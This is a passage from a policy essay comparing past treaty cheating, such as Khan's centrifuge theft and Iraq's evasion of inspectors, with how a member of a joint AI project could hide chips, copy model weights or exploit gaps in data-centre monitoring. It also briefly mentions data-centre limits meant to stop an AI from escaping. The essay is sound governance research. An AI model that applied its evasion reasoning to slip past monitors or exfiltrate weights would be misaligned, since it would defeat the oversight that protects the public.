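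Two physicists, André Gsponer and Jean-Pierre Hurni, have argued that Iraq also drew on knowledge of magnets used at CERN. Iraq was trying to enrich uranium by sending a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms needed for a bomb more sharply than those of the heavier ones. Experience with large magnets at CERN would have been useful for this work. But the United States had used the same method in the Second World War and later published much of what it learned, so Iraq could have got the knowledge elsewhere. The argument is not strong enough for this to count as a confirmed case.

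After Iraq, governments strengthened the inspections. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, the agency can investigate a suspected undeclared site much more easily, often after a tip from a national intelligence service. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest versions of nuclear verification. But only a few attempts to cheat them are known, and successful ones would not appear in his count. He also notes that every programme the weaker system missed was either discovered by other states or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

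### A permitted bomb and a stolen centrifuge

France built its bomb alongside a joint project and broke no promise to its partners. In 1957 it founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, with West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Euratom's inspectors check that members use civilian nuclear material as declared, but Article 84 of the treaty excludes material that a member is processing for defence. French officials had been working towards a bomb before France signed the treaty, and France tested one in the Sahara in February 1960. There is little sign that Euratom contributed to the bomb.

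The other members could hardly complain, because they had agreed to the exemption. A parallel effort counts as cheating only if the founding agreement forbids it. A member of the European Future AI Initiative that trained its own national model would be in much the same position as France, because the initiative is not known to forbid such models.

The most damaging leak from a joint nuclear project came from one with no autocratic members. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. It used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the lighter atoms. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco. He helped to translate German centrifuge designs, which gave him a reason to read them closely. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan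 with designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts.

One of Khan's Dutch colleagues, Frits Veerman, had become suspicious of him, and the firm moved Khan to less sensitive work that October, but he had already seen what he needed. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco's three member countries failed to stop Khan in time, even though all were democracies with a free press and independent courts, and a colleague spoke up.

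Khan's designs probably mattered more to Pakistan than Dubna did to China or the Indian strain did to the Soviet Union. Baker explains that designing and assembling a nuclear weapon is relatively simple, and that the hardest step is getting weapon-usable material. Khan brought home a solution to that step. The physics that Chinese scientists studied at Dubna did not produce bomb material, and the Soviet army already had a smallpox weapon when its agents went to India. A small leak can therefore do more harm than years of shared research if it supplies the one thing a secret programme lacks.

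### What could pass from a joint AI project

Most of these transfers have an equivalent in AI, though some of the parallels are much closer than others.

| What a member could gain | Past case | Equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Material it can copy | Smallpox strain from India | Model weights |
| Designs | Urenco's centrifuges | Training code, methods and records of failed experiments |
| Trained people | Chinese physicists at Dubna | Researchers who return home |
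| Cover | Soviet medical team in India; the lawful virus stock in Moscow | A lawful reason to buy chips and hire AI researchers |
| Knowledge of inspection | Iraq and the IAEA | Knowing what monitors at data centres measure and what they miss |
| Names of suppliers | Khan's contacts | Only a partial one, because few firms make advanced AI chips |
| Restraint by others | The end of smallpox vaccination | A pause or a ban on training that other members obey |

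Model weights are more like the smallpox strain than like uranium. A laboratory can grow as much virus as it wants from a small sample, and the donor still has the original. When IAEA inspectors check a country's uranium accounts, they rely on uranium being rare and radioactive, and on a store holding less after some is removed. If someone copied a joint project's weights, the originals would still be in place when an inspector came to check.

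Stolen weights could also help a secret AI effort, as Khan's designs helped Pakistan. The chips and electricity needed for training are a large part of what makes a frontier model hard to build, and a thief would get the trained model without paying for them. Khan still had to build centrifuges and run them for years, whereas a government with a copied model could start using it almost at once, though it would need chips to run it and more of them to improve it. MacAskill's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founding states would make them harder to steal.

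Methods and people would be much harder for a joint project to hold back. Researchers remember what worked and what failed, and knowing what failed can save a second team months of effort. The American government could not keep thousands of Chinese students from going home even during a war. A joint AI project could keep some of its staff away from the most sensitive work. But governments join such projects partly so that their scientists can learn, and a member whose researchers learned nothing would soon question its funding of the project.

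Iraq's experience suggests that starting with weak inspections is risky. Baker recommends beginning AI verification with a limited system that governments can strengthen quickly when they find the political will, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. This is sensible if the alternative is no system, but a member would have time to study the early system's gaps. The agency closed the gap that Iraq had used only after a war exposed it, and a secret AI effort might produce something useful much sooner than a nuclear programme.

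A member could benefit from other members' restraint without taking anything from the joint project. The Soviet smallpox weapon became more dangerous when other countries stopped vaccinating, regardless of what Soviet agents had brought back from India. A secret AI effort would gain in the same way if the other members kept to a pause.

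## Do autocracies hide violations better than democracies?

Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge designs from a project of three democracies, while the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme from its treaty partners for years. Single cases like these can support almost any view about whether closed states cheat more, hide it better or deserve less trust. Political scientists have therefore counted many cases, but they can count only the violations that somebody discovered.

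### What researchers have counted

The historical record includes only the violations that outsiders discovered, so a group's recorded violation rate is its true rate multiplied by the share discovered. Suppose that democracies and autocracies each have 4 known violations for every 100 agreements. If outsiders discover 80 per cent of the democratic violations but only 40 per cent of the autocratic ones, the true rates are 5 and 10 per 100. Researchers can't work out the share discovered from the record alone, so equal recorded rates could hide a large difference in behaviour.

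The most relevant statistical work is on nuclear weapons. Most studies before *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to pursue them. Way and Weeks argued that these studies had lumped together very different autocracies. They looked separately at personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the army, the party and the rest of the state, and found that these were substantially more likely to seek nuclear weapons than other governments.

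The figures are in a longer draft, *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), which covers 1946 to 2009. For most of that period, Way and Weeks judged how personal a leader's rule was from eight questions, such as whether he controlled the security forces himself. Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 per cent of their years in power according to one list of programmes and 7 per cent according to another, compared with 2.7 and 2.1 per cent for all other governments. Some of this gap could exist because personalist regimes are slow at building bombs and so spend more years trying. Way and Weeks therefore also tested how often governments start a programme, and in one model the yearly risk was about two and a half times as high under a personalist ruler. That estimate is rough, because the lists contain only 15 to 17 starts.

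A state can also pursue a bomb without breaking a promise. Britain, France and Israel all appear on the lists, but none had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to do without nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks mention a 2011 study by Miller and Sagan, which suggests that democracies keep their commitments more durably after joining the NPT. That finding is closer to the claim that closed states cheat more, though it covers only one treaty.

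Undiscovered programmes could distort these figures, but probably not enough to create the whole gap. For that to happen, outsiders would have to discover personalist programmes two or three times as often as everyone else's. If dictators hide their work better, the true gap is larger than the recorded one. But intelligence agencies watched Iraq and Libya much more closely than Switzerland, which was considering a bomb until 1970, so closer scrutiny may explain part of the gap.

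Susan Koch, a former White House arms control official, argues that authoritarian governments are more prone to noncompliance. She made this argument at a symposium that the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control, published as *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026). Her evidence is four cases: Germany after the First World War, the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea. The German violations, however, began under elected governments. Koch acknowledges that her sample may be skewed because it contains only violators. To show that autocracies violate more often, she would also need to count the autocracies and democracies that complied.

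James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland built an index of government openness, based on how much economic data 125 countries reported to the World Bank from 1980 to 2010. Democracies reported more. They also found that transparency makes democracies more stable but may make autocracies less so, according to Princeton SPIA's *Q&A* about their book. Citizens can protest together more easily when they learn from published figures that their neighbours are suffering too. A dictator therefore has a reason for secrecy unrelated to treaties, and a country that publishes little may only be hiding its unemployment. The index also can't detect lies, because a government that reports false figures scores as well as an honest one.

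The political scientist Xinyuan Dai has argued that domestic groups help enforce treaties. People who suffer from a violation may notice it without inspectors, and in a democracy they can punish the government at the next election. Dai applied this argument to European agreements on acid rain. This kind of enforcement works less well for weapons, because a secret laboratory usually harms nobody nearby until something leaks, as happened in Sverdlovsk.

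### Democracies with secret weapons work

In *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, Shearer (1984), an Air Force colonel, thought it "nearly impossible" for the United States to secretly plan, develop and deploy forces that broke a treaty. He thought such a programme would have practically no chance of getting approval or money. This is plausible for a fleet of bombers, but several democracies have kept smaller weapons projects secret, sometimes for many years.

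An elected German government hid its violations of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles partly by moving them to a closed country. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade it aircraft, tanks and poison gas. From 1922, the army and the aircraft maker Junkers arranged to do some of the forbidden work in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go. The Manchester Guardian exposed the arrangement in December 1926. Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democratic deputy, then denounced it in the Reichstag, and the government fell the next day. But the work continued, and the Allied inspectors left Germany at the end of January 1927. A secret school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, kept training German pilots until 1933.

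Germany's courts then punished people for revealing the secret. In March 1929 Die Weltbühne, a weekly edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by Walter Kreiser on secret military aviation. Kreiser had taken some of his material from the minutes of a Reichstag committee. The government prosecuted both men, and in November 1931 the country's highest court sentenced each to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. Kreiser fled to France, and Ossietzky served about seven months before an amnesty freed him.

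Israel never signed the NPT, so its bomb did not break that treaty. But it had assured the United States that its reactor near Dimona was for peaceful purposes, and had made Norway a similar promise in return for heavy water. Construction began around 1958, and American intelligence and the foreign press had exposed the reactor by December 1960. American scientists visited several times during the 1960s, but the Israelis did not show them the underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. The two lists that Way and Weeks use date Israel's first bomb to 1966 and 1969.

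The public learned how Israel made its nuclear weapons only in October 1986, when the Sunday Times in London published a story based on photographs and a detailed description from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona. By then, Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him. An Israeli court convicted him in a closed trial, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than half of them in solitary confinement. Israel had competitive elections, independent courts and a lively press, but military censors kept its newspapers from investigating Dimona. On this subject, a potential whistleblower in Israel faced some of the same obstacles as one in a closed state.

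In August 2004, South Korea, a member of the NPT, told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about a fifth of a gram of uranium in 2000. It also admitted that scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982. Both quantities were far too small for a bomb, which needs kilograms. The government said it had not known about the laser work. Inspectors had found suspicious traces at one site in the late 1990s, and in February 2004 South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect, which obliged it to declare more of its research.

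The South Korean plutonium experiment took place under a military dictatorship and the laser experiment under a democracy. Elected governments later failed to report the plutonium for about 16 years. Both experiments came to light because of a stronger inspection agreement, not through an election, a court case or a newspaper investigation.

| Secret | Began | Became public | Years hidden | What exposed it |
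|---|---|---|---|---|
| German military work in the Soviet Union | 1922 | 1926 | 4 | A British newspaper |
| Israel's reactor | about 1958 | 1960 | 2 | American intelligence and the foreign press |
| Details of Israel's bomb-making | 1966 or 1969 | 1986 | 17 to 20 | A technician and a British newspaper |
| South Korea's plutonium experiment | 1982 | 2004 | 22 | A declaration to the IAEA |
| South Korea's laser experiment | 2000 | 2004 | 4 | A declaration to the IAEA |
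| Soviet violation of the BWC | 1975 | 1992 | 17 | A defector, then President Yeltsin's admission |

These cases are not a fair sample, and the years depend on what counts as exposure. American agencies had concluded by the late 1960s that Israel probably had the bomb, and Vladimir Pasechnik told Western governments about the Soviet programme in 1989, three years before Yeltsin publicly admitted it. Still, the table gives little support to the idea that democracies can't keep this kind of secret. No domestic newspaper made the main disclosure in any of these cases, although German papers did expose other secret rearmament. In 1927 the Berliner Tageblatt found that a navy captain had been putting secret military funds into a film company.

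The democratic projects were much smaller than the Soviet one, which had dozens of sites. The United States did hide a larger project during the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people without most of Congress knowing. But the public accepted wartime censorship, no treaty forbade the work, and the secret lasted only about three years. Soviet spies also infiltrated the project. A democracy would find it much harder to hide a project of that size in peacetime.

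### Who was willing to accept inspectors

If closed states avoided inspection because they meant to cheat, their negotiators should have offered much less of it. Allan Krass checked this in a 1985 chapter for SIPRI, using another researcher's compilation of arms control proposals. Some form of intrusive monitoring was included in 20 of 22 American proposals, 6 of 9 Soviet ones, and another four that the two governments made jointly. American officials were therefore wrong to say, as they often did, that the Soviets had never been willing to discuss on-site inspection.

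These numbers are a much weaker guide to how willing each side was. The main difference is that Washington made more proposals. Intrusive monitoring appeared in 91 per cent of the American proposals and 67 per cent of the Soviet ones, but if two more Soviet proposals had included it, the shares would have been almost equal. Both sides also made offers that they expected the other to reject. Some of the Soviet ones came with calls for general and complete disarmament, which had no chance of success. The chief American negotiator in the SALT I talks said President Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. He thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse.

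The United States could also relax its demands for inspection when it wanted a deal. Shearer notes that it stopped insisting on on-site inspection to get SALT I in 1972, once satellites could count launchers. He also suggested inviting Soviet inspectors to the United States without requiring the Soviet Union to reciprocate. This made sense if American compliance was already so visible that inspectors would learn little more.

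The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 tested Soviet willingness to accept inspection. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. American inspectors checked the declared Soviet bases, watched the destruction of the missiles and could return at short notice. They also kept a permanent post outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In 1990 it emerged that before signing, Moscow had quietly given some missiles of a banned type to its East European allies. Still, the Soviet Union had accepted the kind of inspection that Leebaert, writing months earlier, had expected it to resist.

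The United States, meanwhile, had become more cautious. Early in 1987, American negotiators had proposed inspections of suspicious sites almost anywhere. When the Soviet Union accepted the idea in principle, American intelligence agencies and defence companies had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in their buildings. In August the United States withdrew the demand and offered a narrower plan. It argued, correctly, that a complete ban on the missiles would be easier to check than a limit on their number, but it was also worried about exposing American secrets.

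The United States also reversed its position in the chemical weapons talks. It proposed far-reaching challenge inspections in 1984, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987, but by 1991 the United States wanted to weaken them. In 1998, after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, it passed a law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, a right the convention does not give its members.

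The United States gave its clearest refusal on 25 July 2001, when it rejected the draft protocol to the BWC. The protocol would have required members to declare certain laboratories and allow visits to them, as well as investigations of suspected violations. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that it would probably not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and commercial secrets. Both objections were reasonable, because inspectors learn nothing about an undeclared laboratory by visiting a declared one, and the drug industry had already had an unpleasant experience with Russian inspectors. But American allies in Europe thought the draft was better than no inspections.

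Six weeks later, the New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ production plant from ordinary commercial equipment. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal. Some arms control experts thought the bomblet broke the treaty, which bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes. Inspectors under the protocol might have questioned these projects.

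The episode weakens part of the asymmetry claim, because an open society kept questionable work secret from its treaty partners for several years and rejected inspections that might have exposed it. But it also supports the claim, because American reporters then uncovered the work and published the story without going to prison, which nobody in the Soviet Union could have done for Biopreparat.

### Technology, stakes and the kind of autocracy

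Between 1988 and 1991, the Soviet Union under Gorbachev let American inspectors watch it destroy missiles while it lied to Western governments about its biological weapons. The same leaders of the same closed state did both, so differences between autocracies and democracies can't explain the contrast. Missiles were much easier to find and count than germ weapons, and the missile treaty gave inspectors clear rights, which the BWC did not. But technology can't be the whole explanation, because Gorbachev also had political reasons to choose the missile deal, and closing Biopreparat would have meant confronting his own generals over a violation he had inherited.

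Koch thinks that differences in stakes and resolve may be the most important cause of violations. In three of her four cases, the violator cared much more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. After French troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, Germany ended some of its violations for a while, but by the end of the decade Britain and France had grown tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles. Soviet leaders built the Krasnoyarsk radar even though they expected the Americans to see it, because they assumed that the United States would not insist on its removal.

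A government that expects no punishment may not bother to hide its violations. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. He was candid because he thought, correctly, that France and Britain would do little. The Weimar Republic, though a democracy, had worked hard to conceal far smaller violations, so a government's openness alone does not determine how much it hides.

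Way and Weeks's findings suggest that personalist dictators are the autocrats most likely to start a nuclear programme. Such a ruler has few colleagues who can stop him, and he often fears his own army. A bomb controlled by scientists can deter foreign enemies without giving generals the means to stage a coup. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* notes that two dictators who had ended their nuclear programmes later lost power and their lives. A dictator who believes that disarming could get him killed will accept a high risk of exposure.

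Personalist dictators are not necessarily good at running weapons programmes. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), which compares Iraq and Libya, notes that some dictators succeeded, others came close and others failed spectacularly. On one of the lists that Way and Weeks use, Libya pursued a bomb for 33 years and never got one. A slow programme gives outsiders more time to find it. The Soviet Union, which committed the largest known violation of the BWC, was a different kind of autocracy, with a powerful party and a capable bureaucracy. The draft classifies Stalin as a personalist dictator but not Khrushchev, and Brezhnev, who left most military decisions to the Ministry of Defence, does not fit the description well either. The governments most tempted to cheat may therefore not be the best at hiding it.

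A leader's background may also matter. Yukawa, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo, found that between 1945 and 2000, leaders who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Studying abroad may have changed their views, or the families that sent them may already have had different views. Either way, two autocracies with similar institutions can behave differently.

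Whether a state is a democracy or an autocracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it will seek forbidden weapons or how long it can keep a small, well-guarded laboratory secret. Regime type matters much more for the secrecy of a large peacetime project, because thousands of people would have to keep quiet and a democracy has fewer ways to make them. A democracy also has more ways to stop a violation once it comes out, although Weimar Germany shows that exposure does not guarantee that the violation will stop.

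Governments sometimes distrust closed states less than the asymmetry claim suggests. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and in 2008 Russia began testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. At the same symposium as Koch, Christopher Ford, an official in the first Trump administration, said that Washington knew about the tests soon afterwards but did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014. Britain, France and Germany took even longer to accept the accusation, apparently because they feared that doing so would end the treaty. Ford's administration withdrew from the treaty in 2019, so he had reason to stress these delays. But if his account is right, Russian secrecy was not the main obstacle, because American intelligence had found the violation and elected governments preferred not to talk about it.

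## What would a secret AI effort beside a joint project need?

Closed states have their greatest advantage in hiding large projects, so their advantage in hiding a secret AI effort depends on how large it would have to be. Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, skilled people, algorithms (the methods for training it) and data. A member of a joint project would already have some of these and could get others from its partners.

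### Three ways to cheat

A member could run a separate project on undeclared chips at an undeclared site. It would have to obtain its own chips and electricity, but its researchers could use experience they gained in the joint laboratory.

It could also secretly train a model on declared chips, in a data centre that officially serves companies, scientists or government departments. Most of the world's AI chips are not at the frontier laboratories. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025. The leading American developers together probably used less than half.

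China is the autocracy with the most AI compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 it had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through lawful purchases and its own production. Diverting about 8 per cent of these would yield 100,000 without requiring a new building or power line. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its estimate of the total as highly variable, so outsiders could easily overlook a diversion of 8 per cent.

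Finally, a member could take the joint project's weights, methods or trained staff into a national programme, much as Khan took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. The programme would then need far fewer chips, because the joint project would already have done the training.

| Input | Separate project on undeclared chips | Hidden work on declared chips | Taking weights, methods or staff home |
|---|---|---|---|
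| Chips | Must come from outside the declared stock | Already in place | Some to run a copied model, more to improve it |
| Power | Needs a new supply | Already in place | Depends on the number of chips |
| People | Its own researchers, plus any who return | The same | Trained in the joint project |
| Algorithms | Public research, plus what returning staff remember | The same | From the joint project |
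| Data | Its own | Its own | Mostly unnecessary with copied weights |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure that monitored facilities aren't used for anything forbidden. These jobs cover undeclared chips and the misuse of declared ones, but not a researcher who leaves with the model weights, because the scheme deals only with hardware. A government could also combine methods of cheating, for example by running a copied model on undeclared chips.

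### How many chips could go missing?

Nobody knows how many chips a secret project would have. A researcher on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thinks that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a strict monitoring regime, but says this is a guess. The estimate covers all the chips that would escape, so a single member's secret project might have only some of them.

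Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can disappear. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and exceeds the top of the MIRI range. But a joint project might put inspectors in Chinese data centres, which export controls did not do, and the smuggled chips probably went to many buyers.

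A higher estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. According to a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, the group thinks a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. This is three times the top of the MIRI range, mainly because the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by 2029. The two estimates are much closer as shares of the world's stock, since the MIRI range comes to between 0.05 and 2.3 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025.

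The AI Futures estimate assumes that diversion begins a year before the deal. Governments would probably negotiate a joint project for at least that long, so a member that planned to cheat could start setting chips aside before it had promised anything. Soviet leaders similarly planned their secret programme before signing the BWC.

### What could the hidden chips train?

Analysts measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run typically achieves about 40 per cent of that. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so *N* chips perform

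*N* × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ *N* × 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a year.

For 100,000 chips, this is about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The hidden chips could perform that many in about five months.

Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch AI had recorded as of July 2026, but developers often don't disclose their training compute, so newer models may well have used more. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The table's last column uses this extrapolation. The power figures in the table are based on 1.5 kilowatts per chip, roughly the ratio at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis.

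| Hidden H100-equivalents | Operations a year | Power | Time to match Grok 4 | Time to match a mid-2026 run (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 15 MW | 4 years | 20 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 150 MW | 5 months | 2 years |
| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 750 MW | 1 month | 5 months |

So the MIRI range includes both an effort too small to train a frontier model from scratch and one that could do it within months.

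These times understate how long a cheat would need, because they assume every hidden chip is used for a single successful run. Laboratories also use chips for experiments and failed attempts, and if those took half the compute, all the times would double. A team that spends four years training one model is also stuck with the methods it started with, and a team that began two years later with better methods might finish first. Epoch AI has used this trade-off to estimate the longest training run worth doing.

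The power figures may be too high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s and says that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A site with the same computing power but chips two years newer would need less than half the electricity, perhaps 60 MW. A large state could supply that without much trouble, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate more.

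### Better algorithms make small efforts more dangerous

Matching Grok 4 may be the wrong test, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, therefore proposes much lower limits. Its draft agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for any above 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues also set the limits low because, they admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

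At the bottom of the MIRI range, 10,000 chips would pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in three days. In less than twelve days, they could perform the roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025.

A simple formula shows how progress in algorithms helps a small effort. Suppose a model needs *C* operations with today's methods, a secret project can perform *A* operations a year, and better methods divide the compute needed by *r* each year. If *C* is larger than *A*, the project can train the model in a one-year run after waiting

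*t* = ln(*C* / *A*) / ln(*r*) years.

If *r* is 3, a figure chosen only for illustration, a project with 10,000 chips could start a one-year run to match Grok 4 after about 15 months, and one to match the extrapolated mid-2026 run after about 2 years and 9 months. By then the joint project would have advanced further, unless it had paused. A secret effort aimed only at building a model that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons doesn't need to catch up with the joint project.

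The waiting time also depends on whether the secret project can get the better methods. The MIRI researcher cites early research showing that developers found and tested about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s. If that is typical, a small secret laboratory could do a good deal of research itself. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it at full size takes many more chips.

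Members of a joint project would learn its methods through their own scientists. The AI Futures Project's plan makes AI research public, so it assumes that any secret project will have the latest published algorithms. It also tries to make progress depend on adding chips. As one reply under *Additional research for Plan A* puts it, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". If a joint project took this approach, its members would gain less from taking methods home.

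The forecaster Tom Davidson has objected that the plan piles up "dry tinder", because governments could quickly turn the extra chips to dangerous research if the agreement broke down. A member with more declared chips could also divert more of them while the agreement was still in force. One response is to limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve, but a secret project would then benefit from every improvement that leaked.

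### What copied weights would change

How much a member could do with copied weights depends on the chips it has to run them. Suppose, using figures that are invented but realistic in size, that the model needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations to write each word fragment and the chips run it at a tenth of their top speed. Each H100 then produces 500 fragments a second, enough for ten copies of the model writing 50 fragments a second each. At that rate, the 10,000 chips that would need four years to train a Grok 4 could run 100,000 copies of a stolen model at once.

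Governments have growing reasons to want such a model. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited but were increasing, especially because leading models now help with cyber operations. He said Anthropic had not let outsiders try its Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. A member of a joint project could presumably try the project's models legally and would not have that motive, but it might still want a copy that its partners could not monitor or switch off.

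American AI companies have been poorly protected against theft by governments. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists and found severe vulnerabilities, including American data centres' reliance on key components made in China. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that a project run by the US government prepare a plan for what to do if its weights are stolen. She cites the research organisation RAND's finding that companies may be unable to keep determined states out without government help. In a joint project, one of the governments providing that help might itself be trying to steal the weights.

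A project designed from the start to resist theft could do better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the data centres in *Plan A* limit outgoing data so tightly that copying the weights over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. These measures are mainly meant to stop an AI from escaping, but they would also hinder a dishonest member.

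A stolen model would eventually fall behind unless the thief could improve it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI systems able to do all AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with no additional chips. This might not happen, because a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation may take months. Forethought finds it plausible that the AI systems could work around both problems. If so, a copied model might be enough to start a secret programme that improves quickly by itself. But the joint project would have the same AI systems and many more chips, so it should improve faster as long as it kept working.

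A pause of the kind MacAskill's plan allows would remove that advantage. In three months, 100,000 chips perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or one-eighth of the extrapolated mid-2026 run. This is too little to train a rival from scratch but enough for substantial further training on a copied model. A secret effort of this size therefore matters much more if it has the model's weights.

### What secrecy costs

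A secret project would have far fewer chips than it could use openly. In one branch of the AI Futures scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while about 100 million, or 200 times as many, are doing AI research elsewhere. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures calculated that an effort using the hidden 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

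That estimate could easily be wrong. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the group had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. According to one reply in the discussion, secret projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI systems had taken over much of AI research, because a cheat could hide those systems along with its chips.

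Open national projects can pool resources in ways that secret ones can't. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) argues that an American national project could bring forward growth in training compute by about two years. A government could do this by concentrating its companies' chips and money on one effort, which would be hard to hide from partners who had all agreed not to.

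A secret model would also be harder to test. Companies that release a model learn about its faults from customers and outside researchers, and the money they earn pays for the next one. A secret laboratory could have government employees test its model, but they would find fewer faults than millions of users. No outside experts would challenge the laboratory's safety claims, so its mistakes could be more dangerous for everyone, including the government that ran it.

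Recruitment would be difficult too. MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A secret project could not advertise for such people abroad or let them publish. If it took them from the joint laboratory, the other members would notice that some of their best colleagues had left. Copies of the stolen model could replace some of these researchers, but only if it was good enough to do their work.

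*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says that a state probably could not develop superintelligence in secret because of the scale required. This is reasonable for a project that starts from nothing and must stay ahead of the rest of the world. It is much less convincing for a member that has copied the joint project's weights and hidden 100,000 chips, because its partners have already helped do the work that needed the most scale.

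## Could outsiders find the chips and data centres?

A government that hides 100,000 AI chips has to buy or make them, house them, supply them with electricity and remove their heat. Outsiders can look for signs of each, sometimes without that government's help. It is much harder for them to learn what the chips are computing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that declared chips did only what their owners reported, and checking that nobody is using undeclared chips.

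### What satellites show

Epoch AI publishes a map of the world's large AI data centres, and its *Methodology* describes how its analysts find them. The analysts usually hear of a site from a company announcement, a news report or social media. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for newly cleared land, and then for buildings with cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

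The cooling equipment indicates how much computing a building can hold, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The analysts count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and calculate

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead,

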